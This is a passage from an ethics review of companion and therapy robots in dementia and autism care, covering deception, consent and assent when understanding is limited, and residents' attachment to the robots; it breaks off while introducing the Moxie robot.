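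The existing studies offer only hints. Agitation scores fell after honest introductions to two robots, the teddy bear CuDDler (five people) and JustoCat (four people), though JustoCat's carers did not keep to the honest description. Neither reduction was statistically significant, and the groups were far too small to prove anything. Among children, an explanation greatly weakened the belief that the robot NAO was alive but had no clear effect on how close they felt to it.

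The premise may be true for some residents and false for others. A woman who takes her robot dog everywhere because she thinks it is hers to look after might lose interest if she fully understood what it was, while someone who likes stroking soft fur would lose nothing. So far, very little evidence supports the general claim that PARO works by deceiving people, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it honestly.

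### Therapeutic lies and honest alternatives

Carers faced the issue in the third premise long before they had robots, because they often have to decide whether to correct a person with dementia, distract her or lie. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser ranked these responses in *A tangled web* (2021). As Wang and colleagues summarise it, her ranking begins with distraction and redirection, which work with a person's false belief and involve only minor distortions. It ends with deceptive claims and outright lies. Dresser would allow these only as a last resort, to protect someone from physical or psychological harm.

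Wang and colleagues give two examples of this. In one, a person with dementia believes that her carer is her office assistant, and the carer goes along with it because a correction would upset her. In the other, a man's wife becomes distressed whenever he says goodbye, so he tells her that he is going shopping. The husband goes further than the carer because he creates a false belief rather than leaving one uncorrected, though his wife's distress gives him a clear reason.

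The same ranking applies to the robot cat. A carer's smile when a resident talks to it belongs near the mild end. Getting her out of bed by saying that the cat is waiting for her involves a deceptive claim, and getting up in the morning is rarely an emergency. The carer could say that breakfast is ready, or offer to bring the cat to the table. The remark would meet Dresser's standard only if honest approaches had failed and staying in bed was harming her.

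The ranking also misses some differences between a lifelike robot and a carer's lie. The husband lies on a particular occasion to someone he knows well, and he can stop if it makes her suspicious. The robot cat meows at everyone on the ward and cannot notice that one resident is delighted while another thinks the cat is in pain. The difference is clearer with a talking robot. Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* raises the question of how a care robot should respond when someone asks when her long-dead parents are coming to visit. Whoever programs the robot has to choose a policy without knowing her. A reply such as "Tell me about your mother" would be redirection and would suit many people, whereas "They will be here soon" would be a lie told to everyone who asked.

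The third premise also requires a fair comparison. Sparrow and Sparrow complain that people defend care robots by comparing them with no care at all, when the alternatives include more time with human carers. They expect managers under financial pressure to use robots to replace staff, whatever the designers hope. Defenders usually reply that the extra staff do not exist. Inoue and colleagues note that Japan expects a shortage of care workers even though its government is trying to recruit more. If a home cannot fill its vacancies, its managers might reasonably offer residents an hour with PARO rather than leave them bored.

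But a shortage of staff is a reason to use PARO, not to conceal what it is, since saying "this is a robot seal" takes a few seconds. The Japanese trial shows that homes can run sessions with almost no staff involvement, which makes the robots practical but also makes Sparrow and Sparrow's worry more realistic. Honest alternatives to a deceptive PARO session include the same session with an honest introduction, a visit from a dog, and the plush version, if staff are honest about that too. In Australia, the plush version did about as well as PARO for mood and agitation. The third premise is unsupported until someone shows that these alternatives work less well than deception.

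Sharkey and Sharkey propose that manufacturers and sellers should have to show, as drug companies do, that a robot causes no psychological harm. For sensitive uses, such as the care of young children and vulnerable older people, they suggest a ban unless there is convincing evidence of a benefit. The current evidence for PARO might not meet this demanding standard, and a ban would take away something that many residents enjoy. Requiring an honest introduction while better trials are under way would be more proportionate.

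### What people say they would accept

The fourth premise concerns what the deceived person would want. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked about this fairly directly in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, a survey of 825 American adults. About 69% said they would be somewhat or very uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. A similar share did not think such a companion would make them less lonely. These answers count against assuming that people would accept deception, but people may mind less about believing that PARO is a seal, because that is a smaller mistake than believing that a robot is a person.

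The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, describes a McMaster University overview with more mixed findings. Older adults preferred a robot that could interact like a real person, but also saw a relationship with a humanoid robot as "counterfeit, a deception". These views are compatible, because someone can want a robot to be pleasant to talk to and still object if it pretends to be a friend.

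The public's reaction also depends on the purpose of the deception. In one study, 498 people judged three scenarios based on the types of deception that Danaher distinguishes. In the first, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In the second, a robot secretly filmed a visitor, and in the third, a robot falsely complained of pain while moving furniture. People were most willing to accept the lie to the woman and disapproved most of the secret filming. Many also objected to the fake pain, although Danaher thinks that signals of this kind are usually not deceptive. These results suggest that a kind motive makes a lie more acceptable to onlookers, but they are weaker evidence of how the woman would feel if she found out.

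Researchers have occasionally asked people with dementia themselves whether deception is acceptable. In *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?* (2011), Day, James and colleagues found that participants could accept lies told in their best interests. Acceptability depended heavily on whether the person would be aware of the lie. Wang and colleagues caution that such studies rely mainly on reflections after the event, and that most discussions of acceptable deception still draw on the views of carers and researchers.

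Sparrow and Sparrow want a deliberative poll rather than an ordinary survey, which they would not accept as proof either way. In such a poll, a representative group of older people spends an extended period with the issue, questions both robot researchers and critics, and then votes. The group would choose between robots and realistic alternatives, including shorter visits from human carers. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that it would reject most uses of robots in aged care, but they acknowledge some contrary evidence, including a nursing-home test in which older people were enthusiastic about the robot. They suspect that those people may have enjoyed being consulted by researchers, and would have been less keen if the home had simply installed the robot.

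A poll of this kind would be a good way to set policy for a care home or a country, but a weaker justification for deceiving a particular resident, who might belong to the minority. In the American survey, roughly seven in ten people were uncomfortable with the idea of a false belief. A carer who relies on the fourth premise needs to know whether this resident would be uncomfortable too, and the resident may no longer be able to say by the time the question comes up.

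## Consent, assent and refusal when understanding is limited

Many people with dementia can still show whether they want a robot on their lap, even if they can no longer discuss the ethics of deception. Researchers and carers have to decide how much weight to give these signs, and whether a relative's written consent can make up for what the person does not understand.

### One resident on two days

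In a hypothetical nursing home trial of PARO, the robot seal, a resident named Ruth has fairly advanced dementia and cannot follow the consent form, so her daughter has signed it. Ruth smiles at PARO and strokes it on Monday, but pushes it away on Tuesday.

Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. It depends on the decision, so a person with dementia may be able to choose whether to stroke a robot seal but not whether to join a ten-week trial in which researchers film her and read her medical notes. Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of someone who has capacity and knows the relevant facts. If she lacks capacity for the decision about the trial, she cannot give informed consent to it.

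Ruth's daughter has given proxy consent, which is permission from a relative, guardian or other authorised person for someone who cannot consent. This lets the researchers invite Ruth to sessions, but Ruth can still decline. The daughter may know that her mother always loved animals or hated cameras, so she is a good judge of whether the trial would suit Ruth, but she cannot know how Ruth will feel at a particular session.

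Ruth's smile on Monday is probably assent, a sign in words or behaviour that a person who cannot give full consent is willing to take part. She might also be smiling to be polite to the carer, and even a delighted smile at PARO does not show that she is happy to be filmed. Pushing PARO away on Tuesday looks like dissent, a sign that she is unwilling, but the robot may just have been too heavy on her knees. The carer could check by holding it beside her, but if Ruth turns away again, the session should end. Her refusal on Tuesday does not cancel her daughter's permission or show that she would refuse on Thursday.

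Researchers can handle such changes through process consent, checking the person's willingness again at each session and watching for it throughout. Beforehand, they ask people who know Ruth how she usually shows pleasure and discomfort. On the day, the facilitator says what the robot is, shows it from a short distance and waits for a reaction. She stops if Ruth objects, and writes down what happened so that the team can spot a pattern. Process consent also helps people who forget between sessions, because they hear the explanation each time.

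### What the Declaration of Helsinki and English law require

The Declaration of Helsinki is the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, last revised in October 2024. If someone cannot give informed consent, the declaration requires researchers to seek it from a legally authorised representative and consider any preferences and values the person has expressed. Researchers may include that person only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. If the person can assent, researchers must seek their assent as well as the representative's consent, and should respect dissent. Under the 2024 version, researchers should also weigh the harms of excluding vulnerable people against the harms of including them.

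The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity and requires others to take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she cannot. Someone who can retain the information only for a short time may still have capacity, so if Ruth forgot the explanation by Thursday, that would not show that she was unable to decide on Monday.

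If Ruth lacks capacity, research that would otherwise need her consent must be approved by an appropriate body, normally a research ethics committee. It must concern her condition or its treatment, and the researchers need reasonable grounds to think that a study of people with capacity would be less effective. They must then consult someone who cares about her welfare and is not paid to look after her. In England, Ruth's daughter would advise the researchers on what her mother would have wanted, but would not consent on her behalf. If she thought Ruth would have declined, they could not include Ruth. When nobody close to the person is available, the researchers nominate someone unconnected with the project.

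The Act also forbids researchers to do anything to which the person appears to object, "whether by showing signs of resistance or otherwise", except to protect them from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. This exception would be a weak justification for putting PARO back on an agitated resident's lap, since PARO had no clear advantage over a plush toy for agitation in the large Australian trial. Outside research, care staff must still act in Ruth's best interests and consider her wishes and feelings.

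### How robot trials obtained agreement

*Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia* (Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) reports on tests of LOVOT, a 43-centimetre-tall wheeled robot that responds to touch, with 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Twelve had individual sessions over four weeks, and 30 had group sessions over 12 weeks. The team contacted the regional ethics committee in 2019, and the committee replied that the project did not need approval because it did not involve a new treatment approach and LOVOT was not a medical device.

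This may have been a correct reading of the Danish rules, but those reasons have little to do with the main risks of a cuddly robot, which are that residents will find it upsetting or misunderstand what it is. Some participants cried or became extremely extroverted, and staff quickly took one man away because he "reacted violently after being with LOVOT". A committee that had read the plan could have asked how staff would respond to such reactions.

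Whether an ethics committee reviews a robot study seems to depend a good deal on where the study takes place and what the researchers call it. A Canadian university's ethics board approved a later LOVOT study. The University of Brighton says the therapy part of its PARO project requires ethics approval. According to the University of Sheffield's *PARO the robotic seal*, researchers tried PARO with ten patients on a dementia ward as a "service evaluation", which does not normally need a research ethics committee's approval in Britain. One patient confused PARO with her old pet dog, which the researchers counted as a negative experience, and this could also have happened in a study classed as research.

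Dinesen and colleagues write that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki. Some residents signed the consent form, but for most, a spouse, daughter or son signed as guardian. This is odd, because the entry criteria specified mild dementia, and many people with mild dementia can decide whether to join a study like this. The participants lived in specialised dementia units, so perhaps their dementia was more advanced than the criteria suggest. Otherwise, relatives signed for people who could have decided for themselves. The paper does not describe any assessment of capacity that would show which explanation is correct.

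The team handled other parts of recruitment well. Before enrolling anyone, they held meetings where residents, relatives and staff could see LOVOT and ask questions. They also reported that seven of the 70 people they considered for the study disliked the robot, a number few teams report.

Published consent forms for PARO trials are hard to find, and papers usually report who signed without quoting the form's description of the robot. A form could accurately describe PARO as "a robotic seal that responds to touch" and still leave out what a relative most needs to know. It should also explain that the person with dementia may come to believe PARO is alive, and what the staff will say if that happens.

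Trials also set different standards for refusal. In a PARO trial at Penn Presbyterian Medical Center in Philadelphia, listed on trials.co, a responsible party must consent and the patient must also assent to take part. Another PARO trial on trials.co accepts a signature from either the person or a legal guardian and requires only "no firm and obvious rejection" of the robot. The Philadelphia team should exclude a patient who sits silently with PARO on their lap, but the other team could include them. Apathy is common in dementia, so a rule that treats silence as acceptance will probably include some people who do not want to take part.

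### Selecting participants by test score

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by admitting only people who score above a certain level on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory, orientation, attention and language. Tobis, Piasek and colleagues (2022), in *Robots in Eldercare*, asked 113 residents of six Polish care institutions what they thought of TIAGo, a humanoid robot, before and after meeting it. The researchers assessed everyone willing to take part, "for ethical reasons", but analysed only the answers of people who scored at least 15, the score they considered necessary to understand the questions and answer them adequately.

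That is a sensible rule for a questionnaire but a poor test of whether someone can consent. The examination asks for things like the date and the name of the country, and someone who gets these wrong may still understand that a robot will come into the room and that she can send it away. A high score also does not guarantee the capacity to consent. Tobis and colleagues acknowledge that people who score below 15 are particularly challenging to care for and that studying them requires a different method.

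In their Paris hospital study of ARI, the robot that ran on a language model, Blavette and colleagues accepted people with scores above 10 but excluded anyone with current delusions or hallucinations. This precaution makes sense because a talking robot could frighten someone who already hears voices, and its replies might feed a delusion. A national ethics committee approved the study, and all participants gave informed consent.

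The 28 people in the analysis scored between 18 and 30, with an average of 26.3. A score of 26 or more generally indicates normal cognition. The study therefore shows very little about how someone with moderate dementia would understand a robot that can talk about almost anything, even though the entry criteria would have admitted such a person. Another 13 people joined the study but were not included in this analysis, for reasons that included refusing to engage with the robot, technical faults and withdrawing consent to be filmed. The paper does not give the number of people for each reason, and it would have been useful to know how many refused and why.

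Exclusion protects people from a study they may not understand, but it also means researchers learn least about the people most likely to be misled. Those people will encounter the robots anyway, because care homes do not apply a trial's entry criteria when they put a robot in the common room. *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (2025), which draws on studies of PARO and LOVOT in Canadian care homes, describes a project in which facilitators were always present during the study. After the project ended, the researchers left PARO at the home and later found that staff had placed it directly with residents, without supervision.

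It seems better to include people with severe dementia in short, closely supervised sessions than to let them first encounter the robot unsupervised. The Canadian PARO study shows that this is feasible, since all ten participants had dementia and three were in the late stage.

### Institutional and everyday relational ethics

The Canadian researchers describe two approaches to research ethics. Under institutional ethics, researchers aim mainly to prevent harm, use fixed entry criteria, and usually obtain consent once, on a form. Under everyday relational ethics, they pay attention to the person's relationships and daily life, and must keep checking for consent, including through non-verbal signs.

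They give the example of Mr. Lee, who has advanced dementia, cannot sign a form and has no family or close friends to act as his proxy. The usual rules would exclude him, even though he is already isolated and might enjoy LOVOT. Under the relational approach, a care aide who knows him notices that he smiles and leans forward when others use the robot, and recalls that he likes touching things, so she recommends including him. During sessions, she and the researcher look for signs of assent, such as reaching out or laughing, and of dissent, such as turning away.

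This is a good way of finding out whether Mr. Lee wants to join in, but it does not replace an independent person who can protect his interests. A care aide who likes the robot may see enthusiasm in an ambiguous smile, and a researcher who needs participants has a reason to agree with her. Under English law, the researchers could nominate an adviser unconnected with the project, who could listen to the care aide and still say no. The paper also assumes rather quickly that exclusion denies Mr. Lee a benefit. A trial is supposed to find out whether the robot helps, and the home could let him enjoy LOVOT without making him a research participant.

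The paper is more convincing about people whom staff overlook. In one home, staff invited only English speakers to PARO sessions, so Mrs. Zhang, an 85-year-old who spoke Mandarin, never had the chance to accept or refuse. She watched from the side and smiled. When a researcher invited her to pet PARO, she hugged and kissed it, and told it about her white cat and how much she missed her family. The paper recommends interpreters and staff who speak other languages, though it notes that PARO itself needs no spoken language. But residents still need a shared language to be told that PARO is a robot and to ask what it is for.

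### What care professionals in Paris recommended

Professionals who use the robots have had to work out their own rules. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots in caring for older people*, reviewed 248 publications and listed barriers to informed decision-making among the hazards. They noted that nobody had developed relevant standards for using social robots in care settings. Ware, Rigaud and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an ethical framework for the use of social robots*, tried to fill this gap by interviewing 20 doctors, psychologists, activity leaders and other professionals who had used robots in geriatric hospitals and nursing homes in and around Paris.

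All 20 interviewees agreed that staff should introduce a robot transparently, explain clearly what it is and what it is for, and adapt the wording to each person. A hidden operator sometimes controls NAO, and some interviewees recommended comparing it to remote-controlled objects or cordless phones. One psychologist told patients that a professional was controlling the robot in real time, because many of them believed it worked entirely on its own. DREAM gave this kind of explanation to parents but not to the autistic children in its sessions.

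Most of the interviewees also wanted to respect patients' beliefs about the robot. Like many of the Swedish care workers, they thought repeated reminders would spoil a game that many patients knowingly join. A psychologist said they did not want to mislead anyone into thinking a robot seal or cat was an animal, but avoided explaining so much that patients could no longer project feelings onto it.

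These two recommendations conflict when a patient sincerely thinks the seal is alive, because respecting her belief means leaving her without the information that the introduction was supposed to provide. They are compatible when she is pretending, but staff cannot always tell which is happening, as the Danish and Swedish studies showed. An honest introduction at every session, without corrections during play, would satisfy both recommendations in most cases.

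The advice on technical faults is also hard to reconcile with the advice on hidden control. When NAO was slow to respond, facilitators would joke, "Are you tired, NAO?" Ware and colleagues recommend similar remarks, such as saying the robot might need a break "just like us sometimes". The jokes are meant to reassure participants, some of whom feared they had caused the problem. But other participants believed the robot was sentient and had hurt itself, and a remark about tiredness could strengthen that belief. A facilitator could reassure everyone just as quickly by saying the computer is slow and nobody did anything wrong.

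The professionals' views on consent were less consistent than the recommendations suggest. A geriatrician said that even "a slight disagreement" counts as a refusal. An activity leader set a much lower standard for consent, saying that if people "don't start screaming, crying, or trying to leave", there may be something to build on. One psychologist placed the robot near patients and watched their reactions without necessarily asking them, and felt that consent was obtained "in one way or another". Another explained that residents or relatives give general consent to all of an institution's activities on admission. This can hardly count as informed consent to a robot, since the institution may not own one at that point.

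In their recommendations, Ware and colleagues side with the geriatrician and treat any sign of withdrawal, distress or disengagement as a refusal to continue. But they also report that professionals think it reasonable to offer the robot again at other times, because people change their minds. An activity leader recalled that some people who left, asking "Do you take me for a fool?", later wanted to come back and see what was happening. They chose to return, which is different from staff repeatedly bringing the robot to someone.

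The interviewees said that staff should not insist if a patient refuses every time, but the paper sets no limit on the number of attempts. A limit matters more in dementia care than elsewhere, because a resident who has forgotten her first four refusals cannot point out that she has already answered. Staff should therefore record each refusal and agree in advance when to stop offering.

Timing can also make assent hard to judge. One psychologist said that staff typically offered robots to patients who could not express themselves verbally when those patients were very distressed. A carer may not be able to tell whether the patient is upset about the robot or still upset about something else. The psychologist said that staff never left such patients alone with the robot, which is a sensible precaution but does not solve this problem.

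The agreement among the 20 interviewees, who were recruited because they happened to be available, is useful evidence of what experienced professionals consider good practice. It does not show what patients want, because Ware and colleagues did not interview patients or families. *What helps, what hinders*, a 2024 focus-group study of a robot in group therapy for people with dementia, raised several of the same concerns, including whether participation is voluntary, respect for people who refuse the robot, and deception through hidden control.

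### Parental permission and the assent of autistic children

For children, the adult's agreement is usually called parental permission. American research regulations require it in most studies and normally also require the child's assent, if the child is capable of giving it. They define assent as a child's "affirmative agreement" and do not count a mere failure to object. A child who only sits quietly in front of NAO has therefore not assented. An ethics committee can waive assent if the children cannot reasonably be consulted, or if the study offers an important direct benefit available only through the research.

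An autistic child who does not speak may still understand a great deal. Some of these children communicate with picture cards, signs or a tablet that speaks for them. The planned trial of the robot Kaspar included a picture version of its information sheet, which is a good start, but a child also needs a way to answer. Before the robot arrives, the therapist could put a "stop" card on the table and let the child practise ending a game with it. If the child's tablet has "more" and "robot" but not "no", the child can use it only to agree.

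Researchers also have to interpret behaviour, which a stranger can easily misread. Hand-flapping may express excitement in one child and distress in another. A child who looks away from the robot may want to leave, or may listen better without eye contact. Parents usually know the difference, so a parent who watches through a one-way mirror should have an agreed way to stop the session. Children in DREAM's Romanian experiments who tried to keep their parents close may only have been wary of an unfamiliar room, but a team that took assent seriously would have let the parent stay or paused the session.

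Robot therapy also makes willingness harder to judge, because it often trains children to respond to prompts, and a child can learn to comply with something they dislike. If a child copies the robot more readily in the eighth session than in the first, researchers may count this as both a successful outcome and a sign of willingness. Offering a choice between the robot and another activity would test willingness better than counting how often the child follows its prompts.

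Parents sometimes have good reason to override a child's refusal, as with vaccinations, but they have much less reason to when the child refuses a robot. Conventional therapy seems to work about as well, so a child who dislikes the robot could see a human therapist and probably lose little.

### Whether consent can be valid when someone misunderstands the robot

In *Consent to the Use of Companionship Robots by Mentally Disordered Persons*, Santoni de Sio argues that debates about PARO have neglected patients' consent, probably because people assume that someone with dementia cannot validly consent. He challenges this assumption by drawing on legal debates about consent to sex, where he endorses John Stanton-Ife's claim that people who are not fully rational and autonomous may still, under certain conditions, validly consent to activities they see as desirable.

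Few people would require a woman with dementia to pass a memory test before sharing a bed with her husband, and it would be strange to demand more of her before she holds a robot seal. On this view, even if Ruth cannot explain the trial, her wish to hold PARO matters morally in itself, as well as helping her carers decide what is good for her.

But the law on sexual consent also limits this argument, because in England and Wales a person who was intentionally deceived about the nature or purpose of a sexual act is conclusively presumed not to have consented. Deception is therefore a separate problem from limited understanding. If the comparison holds, Ruth's agreement could be valid even though she does not understand how PARO works, but not if a carer pretends that it is a live seal that needs a cuddle.

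When a resident mistakes PARO for a live animal on her own, her agreement is harder to judge than when someone has deceived her. It depends largely on whether she agreed because of the mistake. A resident who accepts PARO only because she believes it is a baby animal that has lost its mother has agreed to look after an animal, and she may have no interest in a robot. A carer can test this by gently telling her that PARO is a robot and seeing whether she still wants to hold it. Her answer may change on another day, which is a further reason to ask at each session.

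Mistaking the robot for a living animal may also be part of how it helps. *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia* (Shoesmith et al., 2024) lists perceiving the robot as a live being among the ways PARO may work on inpatient dementia wards. The study was small and observational, so it cannot show that the benefit depends on this perception. But if researchers expect some patients to improve partly because they think PARO is alive, relatives need to know that before they sign the consent form. Ruth's daughter might be content for her mother to believe the seal is alive, or she might object because she remembers that her mother hated being fooled.

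To give informed consent to a trial, a person must know that she will be using a robot, because the robot is what the researchers are testing. If she cannot understand this, the researchers need a proxy or whatever substitute the law provides. Assent to a single session requires less understanding. It can still count when she is confused about what the robot is, as long as nobody encouraged the confusion and it is not her main reason for agreeing.

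A refusal should count even if it is based on a mistake. Suppose Ruth pushes PARO away because she thinks it will bite. The carer can tell her that it is a robot and can't bite, and offer it once more. If she still pushes it away, accepting her refusal means she misses perhaps 15 minutes with a robot whose lasting benefits are uncertain, while ignoring it would leave her afraid of what she thinks is an animal on her lap.

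## Attachment, dependence and taking the robot away

Researchers often need their robot back at the end of a trial. Someone who has grown fond of it may then lose a good deal, whereas a resident who never wanted it loses nothing when a carer takes it away. How much the loss matters depends on the kind of bond the person has formed.

### Enjoyment, attachment and dependence

Suppose a care home sends PARO, the robot seal, away for repair. One resident who used to stroke it every afternoon watches television instead and never mentions it, so she probably just enjoyed it. Another asks where it is and is delighted when it comes back, but eats, sleeps and sees her friends as usual. She is attached to it, meaning that she has an emotional bond with it. A third cannot settle at night without it, and staff realise she had given up choir to sit with it. She is dependent on it, meaning that her reliance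 harms her, crowds out other relationships or makes stopping distressing.

Distress alone is an imperfect sign of unhealthy dependence, since people also cry when a pet dies. How long the distress lasts and how much it disrupts ordinary life are better signs. What the robot displaces also matters. A resident loses very little by spending an hour with PARO if she would otherwise have had nothing to do, but the same hour could harm her if it replaces her daughter's visit.

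All three residents might have smiled just as much while PARO was on their laps, so a trial that films only the sessions cannot show how they differ.

### Why therapists may want some attachment

A child who feels nothing for a robot has little reason to copy it or wait for it to take its turn. Richardson and Coeckelbergh, the ethicists who advised the DREAM autism project, report the view that it might be hard to teach social skills "without any kind of attachment". They also cite roboticists who favour bonds between children and robots in some settings, such as hospitals.

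One way to defend such a bond is to treat it as temporary. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used the term "transitional object" for things like a blanket or a doll that help a young child gain some control over relationships with people. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, has applied the idea to robots. If a therapy robot works like this, the child should need it less as the therapy progresses. A child who happily takes turns with NAO, DREAM's robot, but with nobody else has bonded with the robot without getting the benefit the therapy was meant to provide.

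Richardson and Coeckelbergh are unsure whether "attachment" is the right word for autistic children. A child may prefer objects to people without being attached to any particular one. The word also has an unhappy history in this field, because experts blamed autism on parents for many years, a theory evidence has since refuted.

In DREAM's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that it was ethically acceptable for autistic children to see social robots as friends as a result of their therapy, including 12% who strongly agreed. Another 32% neither agreed nor disagreed. By comparison, 85% accepted the use of robots in therapy at all. Only 22% of respondents were parents of autistic children and 16% were therapists or teachers, so the results mostly reflect the views of students and people involved in organisations.

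The question is also ambiguous. A child who calls NAO a friend may mean it is fun to play with, or may believe it likes them back and thinks about them between sessions. Many people would accept the first and worry about the second, which may be why so many chose the neutral answer.

### Eight sessions with Pepper

Philosophers had warned for years that older people might become attached to robots and be deceived by their displays of emotion. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, Van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens. They recruited 17 people from two retirement villages where residents live independently. They excluded the data of two who scored below 15 out of 30 on a cognitive test, and another could not finish. The remaining 14 were aged 61 to 90.

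Each participant met Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot, twice a week for four weeks, for five to eight minutes each time. Pepper gave short talks about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked a few scripted questions. If someone described a happy trip to Greece, Pepper said it sounded nice and continued the talk. An experimenter, out of sight in the next room or behind the participant, prompted Pepper to continue.

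The researchers programmed two versions of Pepper. In the emotive version, the robot's voice became higher and faster for happy material and lower and slower for sad material, and its head and arms moved to match. The other version stayed neutral. Ten participants had four sessions with each version, some starting with the emotive one and some with the neutral one. A control group of four met only the neutral version.

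Participants filled in questionnaires after the fourth session, after the eighth, and at a final meeting without the robot. They rated nine statements from 1 to 5, which the researchers had adapted from a questionnaire about attachment to products, and the average was their attachment score. Other questions covered trust, enjoyment, and how intelligent, likeable and humanlike Pepper seemed. The researchers used the answers to these other questions as an indirect measure of emotional deception. If people rated the emotive Pepper as more intelligent or more of a social being, its displays might have misled them.

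The researchers had expected attachment to start low and grow, but it did not change significantly. Five people had low attachment, seven had medium, and two had high, averaging about 4.1 out of 5. Those two scored high from the first measurement on, but it came after four sessions, so their attachment could have formed in the first five minutes or grown over two weeks.

Both highly attached people had met the emotive Pepper. This is weak evidence that its emotional displays caused their attachment, because 10 of the 14 participants had met that version. If the displays made no difference, there would still be about a 50% chance that both came from this group.

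The emotional displays had little measurable effect overall. People who met both versions gave similar ratings after each. They saw Pepper as more of a social entity than the control group did, and agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper". But with only four people in the control group and so many scores compared, two significant differences could easily arise by chance. More attached participants tended to trust Pepper more, but the published statistics appear to count some participants twice, which makes this link look stronger than it is.

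In a final interview, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, including the two who were highly attached. All three found the deception acceptable, because otherwise Pepper would have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had always known Pepper was a machine.

Van Maris and colleagues concluded that emotional deception seemed to have limited effects in this teaching setting, but that it still occurred and was an ethical concern. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is harder to support, since a person who can say that Pepper displayed feelings it did not have is, at least by then, no longer deceived by the display.

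They also suggested that older adults may not be distressed if someone takes such a robot away, because attachment was not high. This is true of the average participant but may not be true of the two who were highly attached. Thirteen participants were married or in a relationship and said they were not lonely, so the study included few of the people most likely to bond with a robot.

According to the results section, four people said they would miss Pepper, one of them "definitely", though the discussion section gives 36%, which would be five people. Two of the four had low attachment scores. The researchers suggest that they would miss the novelty and the social occasion more than the robot. They might also miss the experimenter, who had arranged ten meetings with each of them.

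### Why a robot should not plead with a child

Richardson and Coeckelbergh advised DREAM that NAO could express emotion but should not express distress to get a child to do something. Their example of what to avoid was "I am hurt, can you help me?"

Honesty is one reason for the rule, because NAO cannot be hurt, but it is not the only one. In one of DREAM's games, NAO acted out happiness, sadness, fear and anger for the child to copy, and none of these emotions was real either. The plea is worse because it pressures the child by making them responsible for the robot's suffering, so that stopping the game seems cruel. A human therapist who said "I'll be very sad if you stop" might be telling the truth and would still be treating the child unfairly.

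Such pressure also makes assent harder to interpret. If a child keeps playing because NAO says it is in pain, the therapist can't tell from that whether the child wants to continue. The more attached the child is, the harder the plea will be to refuse, so a therapist who encourages a bond to help the therapy has a particular duty not to exploit it.

A less clear case is a robot that says "ouch" when a child hits it, to teach the child to be gentle. The "ouch" is still an expression of distress meant to change the child's behaviour, so the rule seems to forbid it. The therapist could make the same point honestly by saying that hitting might break the robot.

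Designers of robots for dementia care have not always been so cautious. Wang and colleagues report that Ryan, a companion robot with an animated face, had the line "I sure am feeling hungry now". The line resembles the meowing that distressed some owners of robot cats, though many people would take it as small talk. When a person may take such cues literally, designers should avoid suggesting needs that the person cannot meet, whatever the cue's purpose.

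### When the robot disappears

In a Swedish study included in the review by Wang and colleagues, a resident screamed and searched for her robot dog after staff took it away to clean it and change its battery.

Her distress looks like dependence, but if she thought the dog was alive, she may have been frightened for it, as anyone would be if a stranger carried off their pet. Wang and colleagues list the case under empathy and caretaking, which fits the second explanation. The right response depends on the cause. A spare might comfort someone who relies on holding the robot. Someone who fears for a living dog needs to know where it has gone, and staff could clean it beside her while explaining that it is a robot with a flat battery. Secretly swapping in an identical dog, as staff did for another Swedish resident, may prevent the distress but leaves the false belief in place.

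A geriatrician in Paris interviewed by Ware and colleagues warned that taking the robot away could cause intense anxiety, crises or crying, especially in people with psychotic disorders. This is one doctor's opinion, given without figures, but staff can easily act on it by asking about a patient's psychiatric history before the first session, when they can still decide not to start. Once the patient is attached, both continuing and stopping may carry risks.

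Another doctor in the same study, who treats older people with cancer, described a gentler way to end a session. Patients hold the robot while staff change a painful dressing. Staff then leave the robot with them for a while, so patients do not lose its comfort while they are still in pain.

### How studies planned the end, or did not

Few researchers describe the last day of a trial. Wang and colleagues recorded how long each dementia study lasted and how facilitators introduced the robot, but not how they took it away. None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, an obvious occasion to say goodbye to the robot.

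The planned trial of Kaspar, the childlike robot, had one of the clearer procedures, which was to phase out sessions for any child who became too attached. This depends on someone noticing the attachment in time. A short taper for every child would avoid that problem but add sessions for families to attend.

Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and the experimenter's contact details, in case they wanted to see the robot again. They thought it would be unethical to study attachment without offering this, but did not report whether anyone accepted. This is a good plan for people who can remember the offer and make a phone call. A resident with dementia would need a carer to do both for her, and the photograph might please her or remind her every day that something is missing.

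Leaving the robot behind avoids a separation but can lead to unsupervised use, as it did with PARO in a Canadian care home. Families may manage better. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 18 of 19 families in a study of a reading robot still had it four years later, although the children had outgrown its lessons. They kept it charged and displayed it in places that meant something to them. This suggests that a child's bond can fade naturally when nobody forces it to end, although families who volunteer to host a robot are probably fonder of robots than most.

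People may also lose a human visitor when a study ends. In *The Woman with the Dog*, Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues describe how a fieldworker and her robot dog became a single "temporary figure" in a Danish nursing home. Residents who had known the two together for months would lose both when the fieldwork ended. A farewell visit, or a handover to a carer who will keep visiting, may help such residents more than a spare robot would.

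None of these teams compared a gradual ending with an abrupt one, so the case for tapering and farewells is based on common sense and experience with human therapists. That is enough to justify precautions that take so little effort, but it doesn't show which works best.

### The end of Moxie

Moxie was a small blue robot for children aged five to ten, sold for $799 by the American company Embodied. It talked using a large language model on remote servers. Embodied's *Moxie Presents Social-Emotional Learning (SEL) for Life* describes it as "a living character" sent by the Global Robotics Laboratory, a fictional organisation, to learn how to be a good friend to humans. The child acted as its mentor. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* says that Embodied had autistic children specifically in mind.

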